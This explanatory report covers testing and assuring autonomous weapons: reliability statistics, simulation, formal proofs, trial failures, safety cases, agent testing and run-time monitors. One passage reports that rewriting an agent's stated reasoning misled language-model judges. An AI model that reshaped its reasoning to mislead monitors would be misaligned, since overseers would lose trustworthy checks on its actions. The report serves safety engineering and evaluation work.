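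Their first condition also depends on knowing the risk human forces pose, a figure hardly anyone has. They think some weapons will clearly meet it anyway, such as those used underwater, in space or in nearly uninhabited areas. They present both conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because such weapons might still, for example, make governments too willing to go to war. For some critics, no error rate would be low enough. *Robots and respect* concludes that the case for calling these weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than critics have claimed, but still strong enough to demand a ban.

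### One fault in 10,000 drones

Suppose an army flies 10,000 identical drones, one sortie each. In one case, each drone has an independent 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong target. In the other, the drones never make individual mistakes, but there is a 0.1% chance that a hidden fault makes all of them attack the wrong target.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 10 | 10 |
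| Chance of no errors | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than 30 errors | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Errors if the worst happens | About 30 | 10,000 |

Both fleets meet any standard that limits the average error rate to 0.1% per sortie. The first will almost certainly hit some wrong targets, and the army will learn roughly how many to expect. The second will look perfect 999 times out of 1,000, and the army may well trust it more as a result.

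Engineers call the second kind of fault a common-cause failure, and Scharre regards it as a central difference between people and autonomous weapons. Soldiers' mistakes are "idiosyncratic", and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but a flaw in one drone's software is probably in every copy. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew the line was there, but testing had not revealed the problem. An autonomous weapon could fail less often than a weapon under human control and still be more dangerous, because many copies could fail at once.

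Soldiers can also make the same mistake together, because they share maps, orders and databases. Former officials blamed outdated data for the strike on the school in Minab, and such data would mislead everyone who relied on it. But people can notice that something is wrong at different times and for different reasons, whereas identical programs given the same input will usually all fail to detect it.

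Most real faults would fall between the two versions. A classifier that fails on fresh snow would affect only the drones flying over it that day, which might be 50 or 5,000.

The army can reduce the danger from a shared fault without improving the software. If it sends the drones in 100 waves of 100 and checks the results before launching the next wave, a shared fault causes at most 100 errors instead of 10,000, and the average falls from 10 to 0.1. Independent errors still average 10. The method also works only if the army can find out what the first wave hit, which is difficult when each drone destroys its own camera.

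Scharre defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a person can correct it, and argues that militaries must add this up across all weapons of the same type in use at one time. Militaries would therefore need to limit this total as well as the error rate. If an army could not tolerate 1,000 wrong strikes in an afternoon, it should not have 1,000 identical drones searching for targets that afternoon, even if its best estimate of the error rate is one in a million.

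## How much testing it takes to show a low error rate

Suppose an army will buy the example drone only if it makes unintended engagements on fewer than 1% of its sorties. Testers fly it 100 times and see none. This is only limited evidence that the drone meets the requirement, because a drone that fails on exactly 1% of sorties would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 sorties without a failure.

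### The number of trials

If a drone fails with probability *p* on each sortie, its chance of completing *n* sorties without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a drone that fails too often to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, a drone must complete roughly 3/*p* sorties without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure probability per sortie is below *p*. The 95% describes the test, not the particular drone. A drone whose failure probability is *p* or higher would pass at most one time in 20, so a manufacturer who submitted 20 designs exactly at the limit could expect about one to pass.

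Each failure during the trials raises the number required.

| Limit on failures per sortie | Sorties needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Before they start, testers have to decide how many failures to allow. If they plan 299 sorties with no failures allowed, see one failure and then extend the test to 473 sorties with one allowed, a drone that fails 1% of the time has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

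The test also often rejects drones that meet the 1% limit. A drone that fails on 0.5% of sorties would complete 299 sorties without a failure only 22% of the time. Even a drone that fails on 0.1% of sorties would fail the test about one time in four. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to the manufacturer but costs more.

At half an hour each, 299 sorties take about 150 flight hours, which is feasible for any serious arms programme. Three million sorties would take 100 drones about 20 months of flying day and night, and the testers would have to keep supplying new landscapes and vehicles.

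### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the trials are independent. A thousand sorties over the same farm, with the same tractor parked there, are closer to one trial than to 1,000, because a classifier that gets the tractor right once will probably keep getting it right. The strength of the evidence depends on how many different places, vehicles and kinds of weather the tests cover.

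The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, with rare situations occurring about as often as they will in war. Suppose one sortie in 500 encounters refugees driving tractors among retreating army vehicles, and the drone always attacks the tractors. The error would not appear in more than half of all 299-sortie trials, even if they matched wartime conditions perfectly, and it would never appear on a test range without refugees. When a front collapses, nearly every sortie may meet such a column, and the drone would then make the error nearly every time.

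An enemy who notices such a weakness can deliberately make the rare situation common. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, described a related problem with ordinary software, whose reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

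Finally, the system must stay the same. Armies update drone software often, partly because the enemy adapts, and each update may remove one fault and introduce another. According to Littlewood and Strigini, running the repaired program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to be confident that a repair has done no harm. An army that updated its drones every month and wanted to show a failure rate below 0.1% each time would need about 36,000 sorties a year without a failure.

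### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Civil aviation faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy until it failed would wait more than a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

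Fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

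Progress slows as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system that, after 40 failures, had been tested for 22 times as long as it could then run, on average, before failing again. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

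Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how long a program with a perfect record is likely to keep running, given no other evidence about it. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000, but about a 91% chance of getting through the next 100. A clean record therefore supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than the record itself.

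Running several separately written programs and letting them vote does not remove the need for this testing either. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Testers have to observe such joint failures to find out how often they occur, which for a very reliable system takes as long as testing the whole system.

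Weapons don't necessarily need the reliability of an airliner. If the limit is 1% per sortie, a few hundred successful trials can show that a drone meets it, and if the limit is 0.1%, a few thousand can. That many trials can't show that it meets a limit of one in a million, such as the one for fuzes. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had set one numerical limit for all software. How low a rate testers can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the money.

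In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, similarly argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. He therefore thinks safety standards are unlikely to require such measurement. A project that could have measured reliability may then follow the standard and miss a chance to reduce risk. For instance, a drone maker who never measures the error rate would struggle to tell whether a second camera is worth its cost.

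In the early 1990s, British guidelines for nuclear power told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. To make a plant safer than that, designers had to add separate safeguards.

### What driverless cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

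Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods as well.

Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). The company still does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

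Waymo's cars were involved in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. Waymo could show this with far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the improvement is much larger than 20%.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also reports a large improvement, with 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. An army that tested a drone in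 only one region could similarly misjudge its error rate in another.

Driverless cars show that software can do a dangerous task much better than people and that researchers can measure the difference. But Waymo gathered most of this evidence while its cars were carrying the public. An army that did the same would be putting civilians in a war zone at risk to find out how often its drones attack them.

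A military would also learn less from each sortie than a driverless car company learns from each trip. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to a federal regulator, but a mistaken drone strike may leave no witness to report it. IIHS could compare Waymo's record with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places, but nobody has comparable data on soldiers. Unlike other road users, an enemy would also be trying to cause errors.

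### Simulation and hard cases

Simulation is the obvious way to run more trials. A computer can generate a landscape, place tanks and buses in it, feed images of the scene to the drone's software and record what it attacks. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that handles one input an hour in use could in theory be shown to meet the aviation target in 32 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Splitting the tests among 300 computers would cut that to less than six weeks.

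Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that the doubts then shift to whether the test set-up is realistic and whether it correctly identifies right and wrong responses. A simulator can easily check whether the drone attacked a tank, because the simulation records where each tank is. Checking whether an attack on a man carrying a rifle was lawful requires somebody to have already decided which simulated men are legitimate targets.

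A simulated bus must also cause the same errors in the software as a real one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grab space debris. The arm appeared to meet some of its requirements in simulation, but experiments on a physical test rig revealed limitations that did not show up in the simulation.

Simulation alone can't show that a drone's error rate is low, because the simulator may leave out conditions that cause errors. Suppose a drone completes three million simulated sorties without an error, but the simulator doesn't include glare off wet roads, which causes an error on one in every 1,000 real sorties. The simulation would suggest an error rate below one in a million, when the real rate is one in 1,000. To show that the simulator misses errors on fewer than one sortie in 1,000, testers would need about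 3,000 real sorties, as many as they would need to show directly that the drone's error rate is below one in 1,000. Simulation is much more useful for finding faults, because testers can check each simulated error on a real drone.

Testers can also concentrate on hard cases. Suppose the drone encounters army lorries parked among civilian ones on 1% of sorties, and makes mistakes only there. To keep its overall error rate below 0.1%, it has to get fewer than 10% of those cases wrong. Under the formula, testers then need 29 error-free trials instead of 2,995.

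The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that testers know how often hard cases occur. An enemy who deliberately parks among civilian lorries can raise the share from 1% to 50%, and the same 29 trials would then show only that the overall error rate is below 5%. The second is that testers know the other 99% of sorties are safe. If they have to show that by testing, they need nearly 3,000 ordinary sorties after all. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software failures tend to come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so engineers are likely to leave some hard cases off their list.

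Waymo combined the two methods by recreating fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The test is useful because it used situations that had killed people, but it doesn't cover new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

### Prior evidence and earlier versions

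Bayesian statistics combines test results with what engineers already had reason to believe. Suppose they describe their belief about the failure probability *x* with a curve whose height is proportional to (1 − *x*)ᵐ⁻¹. After *n* clean trials, the probability that *x* exceeds the limit *p* is (1 − *p*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ, so the earlier evidence counts as *m* clean trials. If it counts as 2,000, engineers need only 995 more to show that the drone meets the 0.1% limit.

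This method also estimates how likely this particular drone is to be good enough, which is what a commander would want to know. But the estimate depends on the evidence behind the 2,000 figure. If that evidence came from open country and the army plans to fight in towns, it may be almost irrelevant, and the 995 error-free sorties alone would support an upper limit on the error rate no lower than about 0.3%.

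When the reliability target is very high, confidence that a system meets it depends almost entirely on what people believed before testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but that its owners can test for only 1,000 hours. The owners would already have to believe that the program met the target, because the test could hardly change their minds.

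People often judge how reliable a new product will be from its developer's record. If nothing else is known beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will succeed after *n* successes in a row at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company whose last ten drones all met their safety targets therefore has about a 92% chance with the eleventh. That is a good reason to prefer the company, but the new drone still needs trials. The estimate also assumes that the new drone is much like the old ones.

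Evidence from an earlier version of the same drone is usually more relevant. After a small mechanical change to a proven design, most of the evidence often still applies. A small software change can invalidate more of it, because retraining a classifier can alter its answers to images unrelated to the reason for the change. Waymo pools miles from many software releases because each release alone has too few for firm conclusions. Its published crash rates are therefore averages across those releases, and the company relies on a separate safety review to decide whether each new release is ready.

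An army could recover some of the lost evidence by running new software on recordings from old sorties. If the old drone flew 3,000 sorties without an error and the new version also chooses correctly in every recording, the army has learned a good deal without flying. But the recordings show only what the old drone's camera filmed, and a new version that turned left instead of right would have filmed something else. Engineers must also keep those recordings out of the training data, or the new version may do well on them because it was trained on them.

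## Verifying and testing a weapon before it is fielded

Flying a drone thousands of times is slow and expensive, so engineers first look for faults in cheaper ways. The table shows the example drone's progress from written requirements to service with an army.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The mission and a list of possible harms | Testable rules and an operating envelope | Harms nobody thought of |
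| Data checks | Pictures and their labels | Corrected labels and a list of gaps | Whether the war will look like the pictures |
| Tests of the model alone | The classifier and unseen pictures | Error rates for each type of vehicle | The effects of flight and of the drone's own computer |
| Formal proof | A mathematical description of the software | A proof, or an example of a fault | Whether the description matches the drone |
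| Simulation | The software and artificial scenes | Faults and rough error rates | Errors the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware tests | The real computer, sensors and airframe | Delays, breakdowns, effects of heat and cold | Behaviour in free flight |
| Live trials | The whole drone and real vehicles | Hits and errors in known conditions | Conditions away from the range |
| Operational tests | Ordinary soldiers and an opposing team | Whether a unit can use the drone under pressure | What a real enemy will do |
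| Retests | Each changed version | Differences from the old version | Faults the old tests never covered |
| Monitoring | Records from use | Failures and signs of change | Mistakes nobody records |

The order is not strict. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing throughout a system's life, and engineers may have to return to the requirements if a fault appears in flight.

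### Requirements and data

Testers can't check the requirement "The drone shall attack only military vehicles" until someone decides whether it covers a lorry that the army has rented, or a burnt-out tank. A testable version might read: "In daylight, over open farmland, with visibility of at least 3 km, the drone shall attack only the 12 vehicle types on its list. It shall hold fire if another person or vehicle is within 50 metres of the target. It shall make unintended engagements on fewer than 1% of sorties." The opening conditions on light, terrain and visibility define the operating envelope.

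Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for harms that the requirements have missed. They list every command that one part of the system gives another. For each one, they ask what happens if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. When they ask about a late attack command, they might find that the example drone can select a tank standing alone and hit it 20 seconds later, after a bus has pulled up alongside.

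The Department of Defense describes a team that used this method on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had gone through its mandatory safety reviews, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is only one case, but it suggests that standard reviews can miss many safety issues when software flies the aircraft.

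The classifier also needs good data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires four datasets. Developers train the model on the first and adjust its settings with the second. They share the third with the testers so both sides measure the model in the same way, and the testers do not share the fourth with the developers.

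The secret set matters because developers keep whichever version of a model scores best. Suppose they produce 20 versions that are all 90% accurate and whose errors are unrelated. On a shared set of 500 pictures, the best version will typically score about 92.5% by luck. On pictures the developers have never used, it will score about 90%.

The manual requires that the secret set share no items with the others. Read literally, that rule would allow two frames taken a second apart in the same video to go into different sets. A classifier that had memorised the first frame would then do well on the second. Testers should therefore separate the data by place and date as well. They also need to check the labels, because a weapon whose classifier learned from pictures of wrecks labelled "tank" will attack wrecks.

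Next, testers run the model on the secret pictures and count its errors for each kind of vehicle. They have to test the exact model that will go into the drone because, according to the manual, training twice on the same data can produce two different models.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification covers every case that a mathematical description of the software allows, while tests cover only a sample of what the software does. The drone's firing logic is a good candidate for formal verification. Suppose the logic has five modes, such as searching and diving, and ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the drone is inside its square and whether an abort order has arrived. It then has 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 possible states.

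A program called a model checker starts from launch and follows every possible step from one state to the next, looking for any step that breaks a rule such as "never start a dive after an abort order". If it finds none, the rule always holds for the logic as described. Otherwise, it lists the steps that led to the violation. For instance, it might find that an abort order gets lost if it arrives during the half-second in which the navigation unit restarts, an error that test flights could miss for years.

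Other formal methods suit other parts of the drone. In theorem proving, engineers use software to help them build a proof, which lets them handle more complex designs. Static analysis examines code without running it and can find errors such as two processes that wait for each other forever.

These proofs assume that the drone's sensors are accurate. A model checker can show that the drone never attacks while its navigation unit reports a position outside the square, but it can't show that the reported position is correct. Farrell and colleagues' 2026 report on a workshop about reliable autonomous systems describes a factory experiment with the same problem. A robot had to hand a table leg to a person only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip were right. The researchers combined formal verification with simulated tests, because a proof about when the robot lets go is of little use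 if the robot misjudges the person's grip.

Engineers can also prove some things about small neural networks. Suppose a tiny network computes a "tank" score of 2*a* − *b* from the brightness of two pixels. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the score must be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the attack threshold is 1.2, no picture within those ranges can trigger an attack. Engineers can apply the same method layer by layer to a larger network, but the calculated range of scores usually grows too wide to rule anything out. Exact methods instead split the problem into cases, but each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce about a quadrillion.

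Researchers have nevertheless verified some properties of networks in working robots. The workshop report describes one such robot, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified aspects of the networks that interpret its sonar images, along with parts of the wider control system.

No such proof can show that a classifier has learned "armoured vehicle" correctly. That would require a formula that picks out every possible picture of an armoured vehicle, in any light and from any angle, and nobody can write one. Engineers can prove that the label on a particular picture stays the same if the picture gets slightly brighter, but this doesn't show that the label is correct, because a network that labelled every picture "armoured vehicle" would also pass.

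Farrell and colleagues note that software built from explicit rules is usually easier to verify than software that learns, but copes less well with large, complicated tasks. A drone's designer could use learning only to interpret camera images and write rules for everything else. Engineers could then prove a lot about the rule-based software, but not about the image recognition software, which is the part most likely to make an error such as mistaking a bus for a tank.

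### From simulation to soldiers

In simulation, testers can cause failures that would be dangerous in the air. They can blind the camera halfway through a dive, or have a child run out from behind the tank. They can also insert faults to check whether the drone's safeguards detect them. Researchers did this with the debris-grabbing robot arm from the previous section. They wrote 20 requirements for the arm, such as avoiding collisions and gripping in the right place, and their monitoring software detected the faults they had inserted.

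The next tests use the drone's own computer, first on a bench with recorded or artificial camera images. A large model may not fit on a small chip, so engineers often compress it, which can change its answers. The computer may also be slow. If it takes half a second to process an image, a drone flying at 30 metres a second will have moved 15 metres by the time it has the result.

Testers can then fly the software on a stand-in aircraft. The guidebook suggests starting with something small and cheap, then working up to more complex aircraft before using the real one. A stand-in is especially useful when the weapon destroys itself, because testers can recover the stand-in's recordings and see what the software was processing when it chose a target.

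In the live trials, the complete drone flies with a dummy warhead over real tanks, tractors and buses. Success on a range can easily lead to overconfidence. The US military rates the maturity of technology on a nine-level scale, and a prototype reaches level seven by working in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system could reach that level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five additional criteria, including data quality and the readiness of the system's users.

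In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the drone. They may be tired and in a hurry, and one of them might type a wrong coordinate, so that the drone searches the next valley. Under the manual, testers should find out whether users can predict what a system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something else. An opposing team hides its vehicles, sets out decoys and tries to provoke mistakes. According to the guidebook, such a team may behave differently from a real enemy. The test is also much less useful if the team has to follow a script.

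### Trials that went wrong

In a US Navy exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice, failed to follow their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was corrected immediately, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*

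Going idle may be the safest response when an uncrewed boat's software can't handle a situation, but it leaves an obstacle in the water. In July, during a test off California with boats from the rival companies Saronic and BlackSea, one company's uncrewed boat stalled and the other's drove into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the sea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat that was pulling it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

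*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, quotes one person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and third-party autonomy software. Testing either piece of software alone could easily miss such a fault. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats, and did not answer questions about why. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

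Aircraft also failed. In January 2025 an Anduril Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, crashed during army training near Hohenfels in Germany, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the problem. DroneXL (2025) reports that an army major said the aircraft still needed better power management in extreme cold. In November two of the company's Altius drones crashed in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, according to an Air Force test summary described in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

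Anduril told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, that failures were an intentional part of testing, and that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad press was "what happens when you disrupt an industry".

The company has a point, because a test programme without failures is probably too easy. But the 2,000-hour figure is hard to interpret without the number of crashes in that time. The explanation is also less convincing for the Altius than for a prototype, since Anduril had sent about 100 of them to Ukraine in 2023, two years before the Florida crashes.

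The failures in these reports were basic ones, such as losing control or not responding to commands. None of the reports describes a machine choosing the wrong target, so they don't show how well the software recognises targets. But a boat should be able to avoid other boats reliably before it is tested on telling a warship from a ferry.

### Changes and monitoring

Suppose an update stops the drone from mistaking one make of tractor for a tank. Testers run the new classifier on 10,000 old pictures, and it gets 9,930 right, compared with 9,900 before. That gain of 30 could come from correcting 80 old mistakes and introducing 50 new ones. Testers need to examine the 50 new mistakes in case they include buses mistaken for tanks.

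Engineers can reduce retesting by keeping safety-critical code separate from everything else. A change that can't affect the firing logic, such as a new map display, then needs only a short test, though a retrained classifier always needs a long one.

AI now writes some of the code. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and software teams must record which models and major datasets they used. The review is much more useful for firing logic, which a programmer can read, than for a classifier, whose code reveals little about what the weapon will attack.

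The guidebook recommends continuing to test after the army receives the drone, because earlier trials can miss rare failures. It also calls for testers to support automatic alerts, timely detection of changes in the data, and the ability to go back to an earlier version.

An army can detect some changes without knowing what the drones hit. If the software flagged two vehicles per sortie in trials and now flags nine, the enemy may have brought up more tanks, or the drones may have started flagging tractors. The army can't tell which from the count alone, so somebody has to look at the pictures before the next launch. If jamming prevents the drones from sending pictures back, the army may have to stop using them until it finds out which happened.

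### A safety case for the drone

A safety case brings all this evidence together. Suppose the top claim is that, in a planned campaign, the drone will make an unintended engagement on fewer than 1% of sorties. Engineers can divide the 1% among three sub-claims, because the chance that at least one fails on a given sortie is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing.

| Sub-claim | Allowed failures per sortie | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
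|---|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks only inside its square, during its set hours and after a valid launch order | 0.1% | Proof of the firing logic, hardware tests, flights | A false position from the navigation unit |
| Inside its envelope, it attacks only listed vehicles with nobody else close by (weakest link) | 0.6% | Unseen pictures, simulation, trials over civilian traffic | Local vehicles or surroundings unlike those in the tests |
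| Soldiers launch it only when conditions are inside the envelope | 0.3% | Operational tests, training records | Rushed launches, old reports about where civilians are |

The second sub-claim is the weakest even though it has the loosest limit. About 500 sorties without an error would support it, but only for the mixture of vehicles on the test range. The army has to argue that this mixture resembles the one in enemy territory, where it has probably never been able to test. If it can't, more flights over the same range won't help, and the army should narrow the top claim, for example to areas that civilians have left.

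In the guidebook, a "defeater" is anything that could undermine a claim. Engineers following the guidebook record each defeater and their answer to it, so readers of the safety case can see which objections they considered. The case can still contain poor judgements, and according to the guidebook, it is difficult to work out how much confidence a whole case deserves, especially when parts of it are subjective.

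For the second sub-claim, the guidebook recommends AMLAS, a University of York method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. Its six stages begin with defining what the model must do for the system to be safe, then cover the model's data, training and testing, and end with its use in the finished system. Each stage produces part of the argument. At the data stage, for instance, an engineer would have to explain why the training pictures contain enough tractors.

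UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, covers the whole system. It sets no numerical pass mark but calls for companies to produce a safety case and keep checking its claims against what happens in use. That approach would suit weapons well, but one important difference is that civilian products seldom face an organised enemy.

A full safety case takes a lot of work, and many developers of autonomous systems have not had to satisfy an outside examiner. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build such systems. Of the 41 who answered a question about certification, about ten (24%) said their system had gone through it. Of the 36 who said which qualities they had checked, 56% had checked safety and 11% security. Yet 45% of those who answered another question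 said a failure of their system could be catastrophic or hazardous.

The survey is weak evidence about today's weapons. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues collected the answers in 2019, only 13% of respondents worked in the military field, and just 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning. Half of the respondents who gave their role were doing research, so some of the systems may never have been meant for service.

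### Testing AI agents

The American manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI, so it leaves out frontier models. The Department of Defense says it will extend the manual when test methods for them mature.

Richard and colleagues examined how well existing testing methods would work for AI agents in military headquarters. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that testers know what inputs a system will receive. Agents weaken all eight assumptions, for instance by choosing their own sources of information as they work.

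Testers normally save effort by sorting similar cases into groups and testing one from each. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that can safely go elsewhere. The other is protecting the main attack, and moving it would leave the attacking force exposed an hour before it sets off. Because both proposals reassign a unit, a tester might put them in the same group and test only the first.

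Teams of agents are even harder to test. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester who compared two designs by running each once could easily prefer the worse one. Using another language model to judge the records would save time but is risky. In one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

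Richard and colleagues find the main weakness in the inference from test results to behaviour in the field. Even if an agent passes every required test and the results are accurate, they may not show how it will behave in a war. They think that, with mature methods, an army could still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a small, defined role, that software checks its most serious actions against fixed rules, and that testers have measured how much its decisions vary from run to run. They also suggest giving evidence an expiry date, so that approval lapses unless somebody renews it.

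They did not test any agents themselves, so their conclusions come mostly from reasoning about published methods. They also did not consider whether human supervisors could make up for what testing misses. Still, an expiry date would be sensible even for the simple drone, because its test pictures become less representative each time the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage.

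## Limits built into the weapon

Some faults will remain in the example drone when it goes to war, however well engineers test it. Engineers can also build in limits that hold even when the drone's main software is wrong.

### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor is a simple, separately checked component that watches a complex one and overrides it before it crosses a limit. In the example drone, the complex component is the software that interprets camera images and chooses targets. This software proposes an action, such as diving on a vehicle at a certain position. The monitor works out where that action would lead and compares the result with fixed limits, such as the edges of the drone's square. If the action stays within the limits, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it blocks the command and triggers a fallback, such as climbing and flying home. The monitor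 repeats this check many times a second.

The monitor doesn't need any information about how the main controller reaches its decisions. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers therefore don't have to verify the limits again each time they change the controller. An army could retrain its classifier every month, or replace it with a frontier model, and keep the same proof that the drone won't start an attack outside its square. It would still have to retest everything the limits don't cover. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

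A monitor also has to act early enough. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the conditions from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. If the example drone flies at 30 metres a second and banks at 45 degrees, it needs about 90 metres to turn away from the edge of its square. With 20 metres added for errors in its position and 15 for a half-second delay, the monitor has to step in 125 metres before the edge. That margin reduces the drone's search area by about 5%.

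Dives are harder to keep within the square because a lorry near the edge can drive out while the drone is on its way down. The monitor therefore has to check the predicted point of impact as well as the drone's position. In the last second or so, the drone can no longer pull up, so the only fallback is to disarm the warhead.

Engineers normally prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 fighters occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

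### The system that pulls fighter jets out of dives

The best evidence that monitors work in practice comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighters, where the complex controller is a human pilot. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system predicts the jet's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, pulls into a 5-G climb, then returns control.

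In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

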